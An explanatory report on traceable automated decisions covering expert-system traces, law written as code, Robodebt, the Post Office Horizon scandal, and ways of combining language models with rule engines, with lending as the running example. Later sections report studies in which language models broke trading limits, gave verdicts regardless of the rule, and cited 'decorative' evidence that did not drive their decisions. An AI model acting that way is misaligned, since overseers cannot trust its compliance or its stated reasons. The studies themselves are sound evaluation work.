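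Swartout found similar gaps in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that adjusted doses of a heart drug. When a patient had too much calcium in the blood, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75. Its trace showed this step but not the reason for it, which is that excess calcium increases the risk of abnormal heart rhythms in a patient taking the drug. Swartout compares the program to someone who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The trace also included bookkeeping steps that were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help.

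Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisor's code from medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something makes its harmful effects worse. It recorded how it had turned these into code, so a doctor could ask for the justification of a step. XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the advisor, though people still had to supply the facts and principles.

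The trace doesn't record the reason for the lender's 36% limit, which is the same gap the tetracycline rule has. In the retrospective *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) says the justification of a rule should record why people designed it that way, including the shortcomings of the version it replaced. He no longer treats it as an objective account of why the rule is correct. A design record is a more realistic standard for a lender, which can't prove that 36% is the right limit but can record who proposed it and on what evidence.

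### Writing law as code

Statutes often state a general rule, then an exception, then an exception to the exception. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others wrote the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program, showing that a computer could apply rules with this structure. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) calls this a foundational result and notes that the program relied on negation as failure. It also reports that government-backed programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany now help drafters turn legislation into flowcharts or decision trees that a computer can run.

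*Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language designed for statutes. It uses prioritised default logic, in which a general rule holds unless a higher-ranked exception applies. In the loan case, a programmer would write "refuse above 36%" as the general rule and attach the exception to it, so the result wouldn't depend on whether the engine reached rule 4 before rule 5. The code follows the structure of the legal text closely enough for a lawyer to compare the two.

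Catala's designers used it for complex sections of the US tax code and for French family benefits. They also proved that their method of translating Catala into a simpler programming language is correct. The proof rules out errors in that translation, but it doesn't show that the programmer understood the statute.

OpenFisca, an open-source engine that began in France, represents tax and benefit rules in ordinary Python code. It stores rates and thresholds with the dates on which they applied, so an auditor examining a decision made in 2023 can look up the threshold that applied then. Rule writers can attach a reference to the relevant law, and the engine can return a trace of the values it calculated.

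France's tax authority, the DGFiP, uses written rules on a much larger scale. It has to calculate what each taxpayer owes from about 3,500 pages of tax code. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) reports that the authority does this with a program written in M, a language it has used since 1990, and that the system had become fragile and hard to maintain. Researchers working with the authority reverse-engineered M, defined precisely what its instructions mean, and wrote a new tool to run and check the code. They hope eventually to prove that the program implements the tax laws correctly.

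The French case shows that a national tax system can run on written rules. It also shows that the rules don't stay understandable without maintenance, since outside researchers had to reconstruct the language the tax authority had written them in.

### Words that need judgement, and rules that interact

A rule engine can't apply some legal terms on its own. Suppose the lender ignores missed payments if the applicant had a "reasonable excuse". Someone must first decide whether her excuse was reasonable and enter TRUE or FALSE. The trace records that answer, but the difficult part of the decision happened before the trace began.

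The lender could define a reasonable excuse as a hospital stay of at least seven days. This would make the rule easy to test, but it would exclude an applicant who missed payments while caring for a dying parent at home. If the lender leaves the question to a member of staff, it should record who decided, what evidence they saw and their reasons. The next section covers the separate problems raised by letting a language model answer the question.

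Technical terms can be unclear too. When Swartout asked medical staff to try the Digitalis Therapy Advisor in 1979, one of them couldn't tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but unchanging. Two doctors could have entered different answers for the same patient and received different dose recommendations, and neither trace would have shown an error.

Rules that each seem sensible can also combine in ways that nobody intended. Suppose the lender adds two rules to its policy. Customers of ten years or more get a higher limit of 40%, and anyone with a special limit can't use the exception for debts that are about to end. A new customer and a ten-year customer each earn 3,200 a month and pay 1,300 towards debts, including 200 for a debt with one payment left. Their debt ratio is 40.6%, or 34.4% without that debt. The new customer qualifies for the exception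 and gets the loan. The ten-year customer is over the 40% limit, can't use the exception and is refused. Together, the two rules penalise some of the lender's most loyal customers.

Nobody can find all such cases by reading the rules, because even twenty yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations. Simpson and colleagues, whose company makes a rule engine, point out that a constraint solver can search the rules for contradictions and for cases that no rule covers. But the refusal of the ten-year customer isn't a contradiction, so a solver would find it only if someone thought to check whether being a customer for longer could ever turn an approval into a refusal.

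MYCIN's designers wanted rules that were easy to modify, but Clancey reports that people who hadn't written the rules found them hard to change. Some rules existed mainly to control when others ran. By the late 1970s, he and his colleagues had come to see the rules as one system that someone had to design and maintain as a whole. A lender should treat its rules the same way and test the whole set after changing even one.

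### Robodebt's unlawful average

Robodebt was a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a much longer period, often a full year. If these figures didn't match what the person had reported, and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

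A simplified example with invented rates shows the problem. Suppose the benefit is 600 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above 100. A woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year and receives the full 600 each time. She then finds a job that pays 2,600 a fortnight and stops claiming, so she owes nothing. But the system averages her annual income of 33,800 over all 26 fortnights, which gives 1,300 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been 600 − (1,300 − 100) / 2, or zero, so the system calculates that she owes all 7,800 she received.

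In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that income averaging hadn't been enough to establish her debt. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement over the scheme. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its evidence included advice from government lawyers in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging didn't fit the legislation.

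Robodebt's central calculation was deterministic and easy to explain, and its trace would have fitted on a few lines. Testing the software against its specification wouldn't have exposed the unlawful rule, because income averaging was part of the specification. Someone with enough authority to stop the scheme had to compare the rule with the statute.

The case also shows the value of rules with a clear meaning. Once the averaging rule was before a court, lawyers could identify the exact step that was wrong, and that step was wrong for everyone whose debt was based on it alone. But this did little to help the many people who had to search for old payslips to disprove a debt, or who simply paid.

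### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A trace can also be correct at every step even if the facts it starts from are false. Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office for its branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. In effect, the Post Office generally applied the rule that a subpostmaster owed any unexplained shortfall Horizon showed, and it often treated the shortfall as evidence of a crime.

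Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the Horizon software, according to Law Gazette. Mayer Brown (2025) puts the figure for the previous 11 years at only 90. The rise from about eight convictions a year to more than fifty should have made someone ask whether the new software was at fault.

The High Court ruled on the Horizon software in 2019, in a case brought by Alan Bates and other subpostmasters. According to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, the court found that Horizon had defects that could make money appear to be missing when it wasn't. It also found that Fujitsu's staff had been able to alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Parliament quashed the convictions through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024.

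The way English law treats computer evidence partly explains why there were so many wrongful convictions. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they relied on its records. In 1995, the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, that the requirement made prosecutions difficult. The commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

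Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason's *Evidence from computers* quotes the commission's wording, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". Mason argues that in practice this reversed the burden of proof, because defendants had to show why the court shouldn't believe the computer. A peer writing in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that this was so hard for the subpostmasters because they could point to the shortfalls, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine the system that held the evidence of what had caused them.

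In a statement reported by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and doubted that changing the presumption would have offered further protection. The failures to disclose were serious, but the ministry's argument doesn't show that the presumption was harmless. If the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable, it would have had to produce evidence about the system's faults or risk losing its cases.

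In January 2025, the ministry published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. Probable Futures, a research project on the use of AI in criminal justice, responded with a proposal to shift the burden of proof to the prosecution and have courts vary their scrutiny across three tiers of technology, from complex probabilistic systems to regulated, rule-based devices. A lighter test for the rule-based devices makes sense only if they are actually regulated, because Horizon's failures came from ordinary software written by people, not from a language model's random draws.

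The presumption was still law on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords discussed it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that peers expected the government to announce a change to court procedure that would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer fault could make their case without proper access to the system. Anyone dealing with a live case should check whether the procedure rules have changed since.

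Similar disputes continue over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran on individual computers. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was still opposing appeals against Capture convictions in June 2026. Its chairman argued that it was unclear how much those convictions depended on evidence from Capture. When Lord Beamish first raised the subject, the Post Office told him it had no information about the program, and campaigners had to help reconstruct how it worked.

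The same presumption also applies in civil cases, so it could help the lender if the refused applicant sued it in England. The lender could produce its rule trace, and the court would start by assuming that the engine had worked properly. The applicant would need evidence held by the lender to challenge that assumption.

### Checking the lender's rules

An auditor can begin by asking where each rule came from. Robodebt's averaging rule would have failed this check, because its designers couldn't have cited a law that allowed it. For rule 2 of the lender's policy, the record might look like this:

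```
RULE 2       over the limit if debt_ratio > 36%
SOURCE       credit policy, paragraph 4.2
REASON       defaults rose sharply above this ratio on loans made 2019-2023
REPLACES     limit of 40%, in force until 28 February 2026
APPROVED BY  credit committee, 12 February 2026
```

A lawyer should compare the rule with any statute that governs it, and someone who knows the data should check the reason. A citation doesn't prove that the source supports the rule.

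The next check is to run test cases on both sides of every threshold, since this is where small mistakes in a rule change people's outcomes. All the applicants in this table earn 3,200 a month:

| Monthly debts | Debt about to end | Ratio that decides the case | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | None | 36.00% | Approve |
| 1,153 | None | 36.03% | Refuse |
| 1,250 | 98, three payments left | 36.00% after adjustment | Approve |
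| 1,250 | 97, three payments left | 36.03% after adjustment | Refuse |
| 1,250 | 98, four payments left | 39.06%, no adjustment | Refuse |
| 1,250 | 98, payments left not recorded | Unknown | Send to a person |

The second case would catch an engine that rounds the ratio to 36.0% before comparing it with the limit and so wrongly approves the loan. The last would catch one that treats missing data as false. Someone should work out the correct results from the written policy before running the engine. If the programmers copy the expected results from the engine's output, the tests will pass even where the engine is wrong.

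Threshold tests don't find every harmful combination of rules, so the lender should also state properties that must hold for all applicants. For example, lower debts or a longer history as a customer should never turn an approval into a refusal. Software can then search for cases where the rules violate one of these properties.

The lender also needs a version history that includes old rules, the software that ran them and the dates on which they applied. Before it changes a rule, it can run last year's applications through both versions and examine each one whose outcome differs. In the example above, this could have revealed that the lender would refuse the ten-year customer before the new rules took effect. The history must remain usable for as long as someone might challenge a decision, which the Capture appeals suggest can be decades.

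Finally, an auditor needs access to the logs that doesn't depend on the team that runs the system. Besides the rule traces, the logs should include known faults and every manual change to the data, with the name of the person who made it. If the applicant disputes the figure of 1,250, her expert must be able to find out who supplied it and whether anyone changed it before rule 1 fired.

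## Combining a language model with written rules

A rule engine can't read a bank statement, so before it can apply rule 1, someone has to find the applicant's debts in her documents and enter a number. A lender could give that job to a language model. The lender could also have a model draft the rules from its policy, or let a model make the decision while a program checks it against the rules. Each arrangement includes a step that nobody can trace: how the model read a document, why it drafted a rule as it did, or why it chose one permitted outcome over another.

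### The model extracts facts and the rules decide

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe thirteen ways to couple a language model with rules, most of them drawn from applications of their own rule engine. In the loan case, their design for reading documents could work like this:

1. A rule triggers a request to the model to report the debt payments shown on the bank statement.
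2. The model returns a value, along with the passage that states it, copied word for word.
3. Ordinary software checks whether the passage occurs in the statement and whether the value occurs in the passage.
4. A rule accepts the value if it passes these checks and a bank statement is the kind of document that can establish the fact. Otherwise the rule rejects the value and records the reason.
5. The engine applies the lender's policy to the accepted facts.

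The system stores each model answer with its date, the model's name and the messages sent. An auditor can therefore see the answer and why the rule accepted it, but not why the model picked a particular passage. Handschuh and colleagues concede that a plausible but wrong value can pass every check.

In tests, combining a language model with written rules improved accuracy on a large set of documents, but not on an easy case or with a small open model. On a portfolio of 376 contract documents, a model working alone answered single questions correctly but failed to give an exact, complete list for any of six questions. When the model only read the documents and rules compiled the lists, all ten answers were correct. Reading the documents cost 43.6 cents once, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. On an easy case with five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs and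 cost less than half as much as the combination. With a small open model, the strict quote check rejected correct values, and accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

### Twelve facts at 98%

Suppose the lender's policy needs 12 facts from each file, and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 are right is

0.98¹² = 0.7847

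or about 78%. More than one file in five therefore contains at least one wrong fact. To get all 12 right in 99% of files, the model would need an accuracy of 99.92% on each fact.

Real errors may not be independent, since a bad scan can spoil several facts at once. The share of files that are entirely right would be 98% if the errors always fell in the same files, and 76% if no two errors fell in the same file.

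A wrong fact doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. An applicant whose debts take up 60% of her income is over the limit even if the model misreads her debts by 100. The remaining 22% of files contain an error, but the share of wrong decisions should be lower. The five-rule loan policy uses only four facts, which would all be right in 92% of files.

### A flawless trace of a wrong refusal

Now suppose the applicant's bank statement showed 1,150 but the model reported 1,250. Her true debt ratio is 1,150 / 3,200, or 35.9%, which is within the 36% limit, so she qualifies for the loan.

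The rule trace for the lender's refusal has a mistake in its first line, which lists the facts about the applicant. Each later step follows from the one before, every rule matches the lender's policy, and a replay from the stored facts gives the same refusal every time. An auditor who checked only the rules would therefore miss the mistake.

Whether the quote check catches the mistake depends on how it happened:

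| Why the model reported 1,250 | Passage found in the document? | Value found in the passage? |
|---|---|---|
| It quoted the line with 1,150 correctly but returned the wrong figure | Yes | No |
| It quoted a line with 1,250 that gives an earlier month's payments | Yes | Yes |
| The scanning software had already turned 1,150 into 1,250 | Yes | Yes |

The check catches only the miscopied figure. It misses the scanning error because the software compares the quote with the scanned text, which contains the same error. In the other two cases, the quote still helps a person find the exact place to check on the original page.

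The lender could also have two models read each document and send any disagreement to a person. If both were 98% accurate and their errors were independent, they would disagree on at least one of the 12 facts in about 38% of files, which would be a lot of work for staff. Comparing the models would also miss the error in the faulty scan, because both would report 1,250. Some evidence suggests that a second reader helps. In a hackathon project cited by Handschuh and colleagues, a larger model read written instructions back, which reduced the share with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2% of 2,078 instructions. These figures come from the project's own files, and nobody has rerun the test.

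### The model drafts the rules and people approve them

A lender can avoid using a model on individual decisions if it uses one to write the rules beforehand:

1. The model reads the lender's policy and drafts rules.
2. Software checks that the draft is valid code and uses only permitted terms.
3. The engine runs the draft on test cases that the model hasn't seen and whose answers people have worked out.
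4. Someone who understands the policy approves or corrects the draft.
5. The engine applies the approved rules to each application.

The trace then covers every step from the stated facts to the outcome. Nobody can trace why the model wrote "36% or more" where the policy says "above 36%", so the approver has to catch such errors by checking the rule against the policy. If the approver signs without reading, the lender applies a rule that no person has reviewed.

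*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a process in which a single prompt turns a GDPR provision into readable if-then rules and a first version of the code. Legal experts then examine the if-then rules, which suits lawyers who may not read code. But the engine runs the code, so someone also has to check that the code matches the rules.

In five trial runs by Handschuh and colleagues, a model drafted a rule from the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." The final rule passed six hidden test cases in every run, though in two runs it needed a repair first. Few policies are easier than this one, and a draft that passes every test can still be wrong in a situation the tests don't cover.

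*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two rules, drafted by a model from January 2024, that ran without trouble and seemed correct but were wrong. One contained a check that was true whatever the facts. Newer models will make fewer of these mistakes, but a rule that can never fail will still pass any test suite containing only cases that should succeed.

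### How models handle nested exceptions

The lender might wonder why it needs an engine if a model can read the policy and apply it directly. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson and colleagues, July 2026) compares the two approaches on rules with exceptions to exceptions. All the authors work with Aethis, which makes the engine in the comparison, so their results need careful reading.

They wrote 225 test cases. Some concern two real requirements for UK citizenship, and others an invented insurance policy. The rest use an invented law on spacecraft crews, which says:

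- A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A).
- People aged 60 or over are exempt (B).
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions (C).
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case (D).

The engine turns these four sentences into one condition:

requirement met = A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but meets D, so they satisfy the requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. GPT-5.4 was right each time.

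All the leading models scored 100% on the citizenship rules, which have alternative routes but no such chains of exceptions. The other results were less even:

| Model and test | Correct in March 2026 | Correct in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, spacecraft | 68 of 68 | Not retested |
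| GPT-5-mini, spacecraft | 51 of 68 | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7, spacecraft | Not tested | 68 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |

In March, the researchers ran Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed, and it was wrong all 70 times, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped. By April, it got 67 of the 68 cases right with the same model name and prompt. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so something in the service had probably changed without notice. The evidence for the other two changes is weaker because each involves only a couple of cases.

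The researchers also tried a prompt that warned Opus 4.6 about exceptions. With that prompt, the model wrongly rejected four people instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20, and its score fell from 61 to 44.

By April the best models had almost caught up with the engine, so the researchers wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at a low reasoning setting and 19 at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. All three imperfect results included the same mistake, granting cover that an earlier clause had ruled out.

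The engine got every case right, as expected, because the benchmark's correct answers come from the same formal rules that the engine ran. It also received the facts as ready-made fields, so it did not have to extract them from documents. The comparison shows that the engine applies its rules exactly, but not that a model can draft those rules or find the facts.

A second comparison does include both steps. The researchers took nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tests, and had their system draft rules for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracted the facts from 949 texts, and the engine applied the rules to decide each case. This combination was right in 900 cases (94.8%), significantly more than any of the three models working alone. For example, Sonnet 4.6 alone correctly judged whether evidence counted as hearsay in 35 of 47 cases, compared with 45 when it was combined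 with the engine.

The engine's advantage is much less certain for simpler rules. On the six tasks the researchers chose at random, most of which depend on a single clause, its lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant. Its large lead over GPT-5.4 was mostly due to the prompt. On one task, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 92.9% when the researchers removed the worked examples from it. The engine's biggest gains over the Claude models were on the three tasks the researchers picked by hand, but they had used the full set of test cases for those tasks while refining the rules.

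So the case for a rule engine is strongest when a rule combines several parts, as the loan policy does with its exception. Even then, a lender would have to repeat the comparison using current models.

### From the decision back to the clause

Simpson and colleagues' engine returns each decision with the conditions the applicant met or failed. Each condition belongs to a named rule, and each rule has a citation with the document, the section and a direct quote. An auditor can therefore trace a refusal to the sentence of law behind it.

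When the model drafts the rules, the system links them to the source text. Every passage of that text has a tag, such as "BNA1981#Schedule1/P1.1" for a paragraph of the British Nationality Act, and the model has to cite the tags of the passages it relied on. Software looks up each tag and attaches the matching quote.

Sometimes the model leaves out the tag or invents one. The system then finds the passage closest in meaning to the rule by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The authors call this step "probabilistic" and warn that it may occasionally attribute a rule to a related but incorrect clause.

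In the loan case, the similarity search might link the exception for debts that are about to end to a neighbouring paragraph on debts already paid off. The outcome wouldn't change, but anyone checking the refusal would read the wrong paragraph. The system should therefore mark every citation found by similarity search so that a person can confirm it.

Even a correct citation doesn't prove that the rule matches the clause. Simpson and colleagues guarantee only that the engine executes its rules correctly, not that the system found all the relevant law or that the model formalised it properly. Experts write test cases that every set of rules must pass, but no independent reviewer has checked the drafted rules against authoritative readings of the law.

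### Checking drafted rules against real outcomes

Most tests of model-drafted rules compare them with answers from someone who has read the same law. If the model and that person misread the law in the same way, the error goes undetected. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, avoids this by comparing the rules with 10,901 annual statements in which Korean listed companies reported whether they counted as small or medium-sized.

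Bae first wrote a rule by hand, and it agreed with 83–86% of the companies' statements. Adding one transitional provision raised this to 89–90%. The provision let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, but it isn't in the main text of the law. Even with it, a rule written carefully by a person differed from their statements in about one case in ten, though not every disagreement is a fault in the rule, because companies can misreport their status.

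Four language models then wrote rules from different selections of the law. No way of selecting the provisions was best for all four. In exploratory results, giving the models the right provisions helped less when Bae graded the rules against the companies' statements than against the handwritten rule, partly because of how the test worked. A lender can have the same problem if one policy officer both corrects the model's draft and writes the expected answers. Past decisions by other staff are a more independent test, although they may contain mistakes and biases.

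People don't always agree on a translation either. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they first agreed on the key terms. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that its model-drafted rules closely matched human-written ones, but warns that models can invent plausible rules and that ambiguous wording leads to wrong or incomplete rules.

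### The model decides and a checker accepts or rejects

A lender that wants the model to make the decision can still put a formal check between the model and the applicant:

1. The model reads the file and proposes to approve or refuse.
2. Software turns the proposal into a formal statement, such as "refuse, debt ratio 39.1%".
3. A checker tests the statement against the written rules.
4. If the checker accepts it, the lender issues the decision. If not, the model tries again or a person takes over.

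The checker's log shows that the decision was permitted, but not why the model made it. Suppose the policy requires refusal above 45% and lets the lender decide anywhere from 36% to 45%. The checker would accept either outcome for an applicant at 39.1%. If the applicant's address led the model to refuse, the log would correctly record that the rules allowed the refusal, but it would not mention the address.

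The translation into a formal statement can also go wrong. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on verifying the actions that AI agents propose, notes that the reliability of such methods depends on the formalisation and cites work on incorrect translations that leave the verdict unchanged. If a model translated the policy's "above 36%" as "36% or more", this applicant would get the same verdict either way. The mistake would show up only when someone with a ratio of exactly 36% applied.

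It therefore matters whether a model helped to write or run the check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that nobody can reason formally about how a check behaves if it depends on a model. It favours checks that don't depend on one, but says it is unclear whether the existing ones cover what companies need in practice.

Models break rules often enough for such checks to be useful. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded shares and cryptocurrencies with play money for about 30 days under written limits. A program scored how well their trades kept to the hard limits, and pass rates ranged from 0.61 for Qwen3-Max to 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some models repeatedly broke the limit on holdings of a single asset. Often they had wrongly added up their existing holdings, the new order and the price changes rather than ignored the limit, and a rule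 engine with the right inputs doesn't make that kind of mistake.

Trades that passed could also rest on poor reasoning, which a checker that examined only the trades would miss. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a pass rate of 0.88, but many of its compliant decisions showed little sign that it had checked the rules, and some relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio.

Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock, its service for running AI models. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary language into formal logic, cites the product. Before relying on any commercial check, a lender should find out how often it mistranslates a policy, how often it accepts a wrong answer, and who measured this. The 94.8% on LegalBench for Aethis's engine, for example, is the company's own figure.

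### When a person should check

The misread bank statement suggests that a lender should decide in advance how much evidence each fact needs:

| Situation | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| Another system supplies the fact, such as a credit agency | Store the reply and pass the value straight to the engine |
| A model reads a fact that a rule uses | Require the quoted passage, with its page and date |
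| A small misreading would reverse the decision | Have a person compare the value with the original page |
| Two documents or two readers disagree, or the quote is missing | Have a person settle the fact before the engine runs |
| The rule calls for judgement, or no rule fits | Take the case off the automated path |

The engine can find close cases by calculating how far a fact would have to change to reverse the outcome. The applicant's recorded debts of 1,250 are 98 over the limit of 1,152, so an error of 8% could have caused the refusal, and misreading a single digit can produce an error that large. Someone with the same income and recorded debts of 2,400 would qualify only if the model had more than doubled the true figure. It makes sense to check close refusals first, because the applicant may never learn which figure the lender used.

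Whoever confirms the fact needs to see the bank statement, not the model's summary of it. The lender can also show the applicant the extracted figures before it decides and let her correct them. She has a reason to understate her debts, so someone should check any correction against the original document before it goes into the engine.

Handschuh and colleagues insist on recording a failed model call, an answer in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and an unknown fact as separate results. Otherwise the engine could treat a timed-out call as proof that an exception doesn't apply.

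### Judgement that doesn't fit a rule

The lender could have a model read an applicant's letter and decide whether she had a "reasonable excuse" for missing payments. The engine would then only pass on the model's answer, and the model's explanation would be stated reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

Simpson and colleagues describe the same limit in their system. When a task depends on a single clause, the engine does little more than pass on the model's yes-or-no answer. The system was wrong in 5.4% of cases on the six randomly chosen tasks, compared with 3.0% on the three with several parts.

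Replacing such a judgement with a fixed rule, like the seven-day hospital stay, makes the decision traceable but can turn away people with good reasons. Bae describes how German health insurers decide whether hospitals may carry out treatments that have a required minimum volume. The decision can depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts", and Bae concludes that no program can encode this judgement. Over four years, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were still entitled to carry out the treatments rose from 34% to 64%. A program that applied only the threshold would have rejected all of these sites.

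The best argument for letting a model decide some questions is that it can read a letter about a dying parent and weigh circumstances that no rule mentions. There is also little evidence that adding a rule engine makes answers to single-clause questions more accurate. But if the model decides, the lender can't show why two similar letters got different answers, and the same letter may get a different answer on another run.

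A lender can limit the harm by restricting what the model's judgement can do. In one of the designs that Handschuh and colleagues describe, a model's verdict can only make the combined result more cautious. If the lender treats referral to a person as the cautious result, the model can refer a case that would otherwise be refused, but it can never refuse anyone. The model may still overlook an applicant's letter, possibly because of her address, and then nobody reviews her case. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the letters from cases that the model didn't refer, and rerun some of them with a different address.

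## Writing reasons that match how the decision was made

Even with complete logs and test results, the lender has to write to the applicant. The letter should include a factor as a reason only if changing that factor would have changed the outcome.

The lender's original policy had a single limit, which capped debt payments at 36% of income. On the applicant's income of 3,200, the cap was 1,152, and her recorded debt payments were 1,250. The lender can give her debts as a reason, because she would have met the limit if her payments had been 98 lower. It can also give her income as a reason, because payments of 1,250 would have been within the limit on an income of 3,473. It can't give her address as a reason, because no rule uses it.

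The test can miss both reasons for a refusal when either one would be enough. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past six months, and the applicant missed one. Lowering only her debts or removing only the missed payment still leads to a refusal, so neither reason passes the test by itself. The lender has to change both together, check that the loan is then approved, and name both reasons. If it named only her debts, she could pay them down, apply again and be refused again.

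### When the answer varies from run to run

If a language model made the decision, the auditor has to compare refusal rates, since the outcome can vary from run to run. The table adds two invented tests to the earlier one with a different address, again using 200 runs of each version of the file:

| Change to the file | Refusals in 200 runs | Fall in the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 188 (94%) | |
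| Debts lowered to 1,152 | 24 (12%) | 82 points, ± 6 |
| Address in another district | 120 (60%) | 34 points, ± 8 |
| Covering letter reworded, same facts | 186 (93%) | 1 point, ± 5 |

The margins are 95% intervals from the usual formula for a difference between two rates:

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The last row, a control, shows no detectable effect. Lowering the debts would have prevented at least 82 of every 94 refusals, so the debts pass the test.

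The address is harder to classify. Changing it would have prevented between 36% and 43% of the refusals, so this applicant would probably have been refused anyway. A lender that named only factors that would more likely than not have changed the outcome could leave the address out, and its letters would then omit a factor that made the difference in more than a third of such refusals. It seems safer to name every factor whose effect is clearly larger than the control's.

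### Deleting the rule that the letter cites

Reason notices often cite a rule, and the lender can also test whether that rule led to the decision. If a notice correctly gives the 36% limit as the reason, raising the limit to 45% in the model's instructions should turn most refusals at 39.1% into approvals.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, ran this kind of test on five open-weight models. Each model read a case and the rule that governed it, then judged whether the case complied. The researchers kept the case the same and deleted the rule, swapped it for a rule from another field, or negated it by turning "must" into "must not". They used up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas, including data protection, finance and platform policy. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed:

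| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The first four models were right in 90–92% of cases with the correct rule in place, and deleting the rule changed their accuracy by less than 4 points. Llama-Guard, a safety filter that the researchers adapted to a task it wasn't built for, was right only 51% of the time.

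The researchers caution that many of these cases were easy. A story about a company that sells patients' records without asking sounds like a violation whatever rule accompanies it. They therefore looked separately at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 of these. Swapping the rule changed 73–100% of the verdicts in these cases, which suggests that models respond to a rule when the answer depends on it. This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the researchers had selected the cases where deleting the rule changed the verdict, and only one general-purpose model clearly exceeded the rate that its answering habits alone would produce.

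There are other reasons not to apply these figures directly to a lender. The standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the models may sometimes not have seen the decisive clause. All five models date from 2024. On two other datasets, Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict more often, in 25.5% and 31.8% of tests, though its accuracy on the first was no better than chance.

When the researchers required each model to quote the most relevant clause before deciding, no model became significantly more accurate on the cases that had shown no sensitivity to the rule, and Qwen2.5-7B became 2.8 points less accurate. A lender therefore can't treat a quoted clause as proof that the model applied it. Files just above the limit are the best test of whether it did, because a model might refuse someone whose debts take up 80% of her income even without a rule.

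### Removing the evidence, and changing only the words

A letter may also cite evidence that made no difference to the decision. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) call such references "decorative citations" in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*. Banks' software produces large numbers of money-laundering alerts, which staff must dismiss, monitor or escalate. In the paper's system, a language model made this choice and cited evidence for it.

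The researchers then removed a critical piece of evidence that the model had cited and ran the alert again. The model was supposed to stop citing it and change its rationale or decision in the expected direction.

| System | Citations to items that exist | Sentences the cited item supports | Score on the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 54% | 39% |
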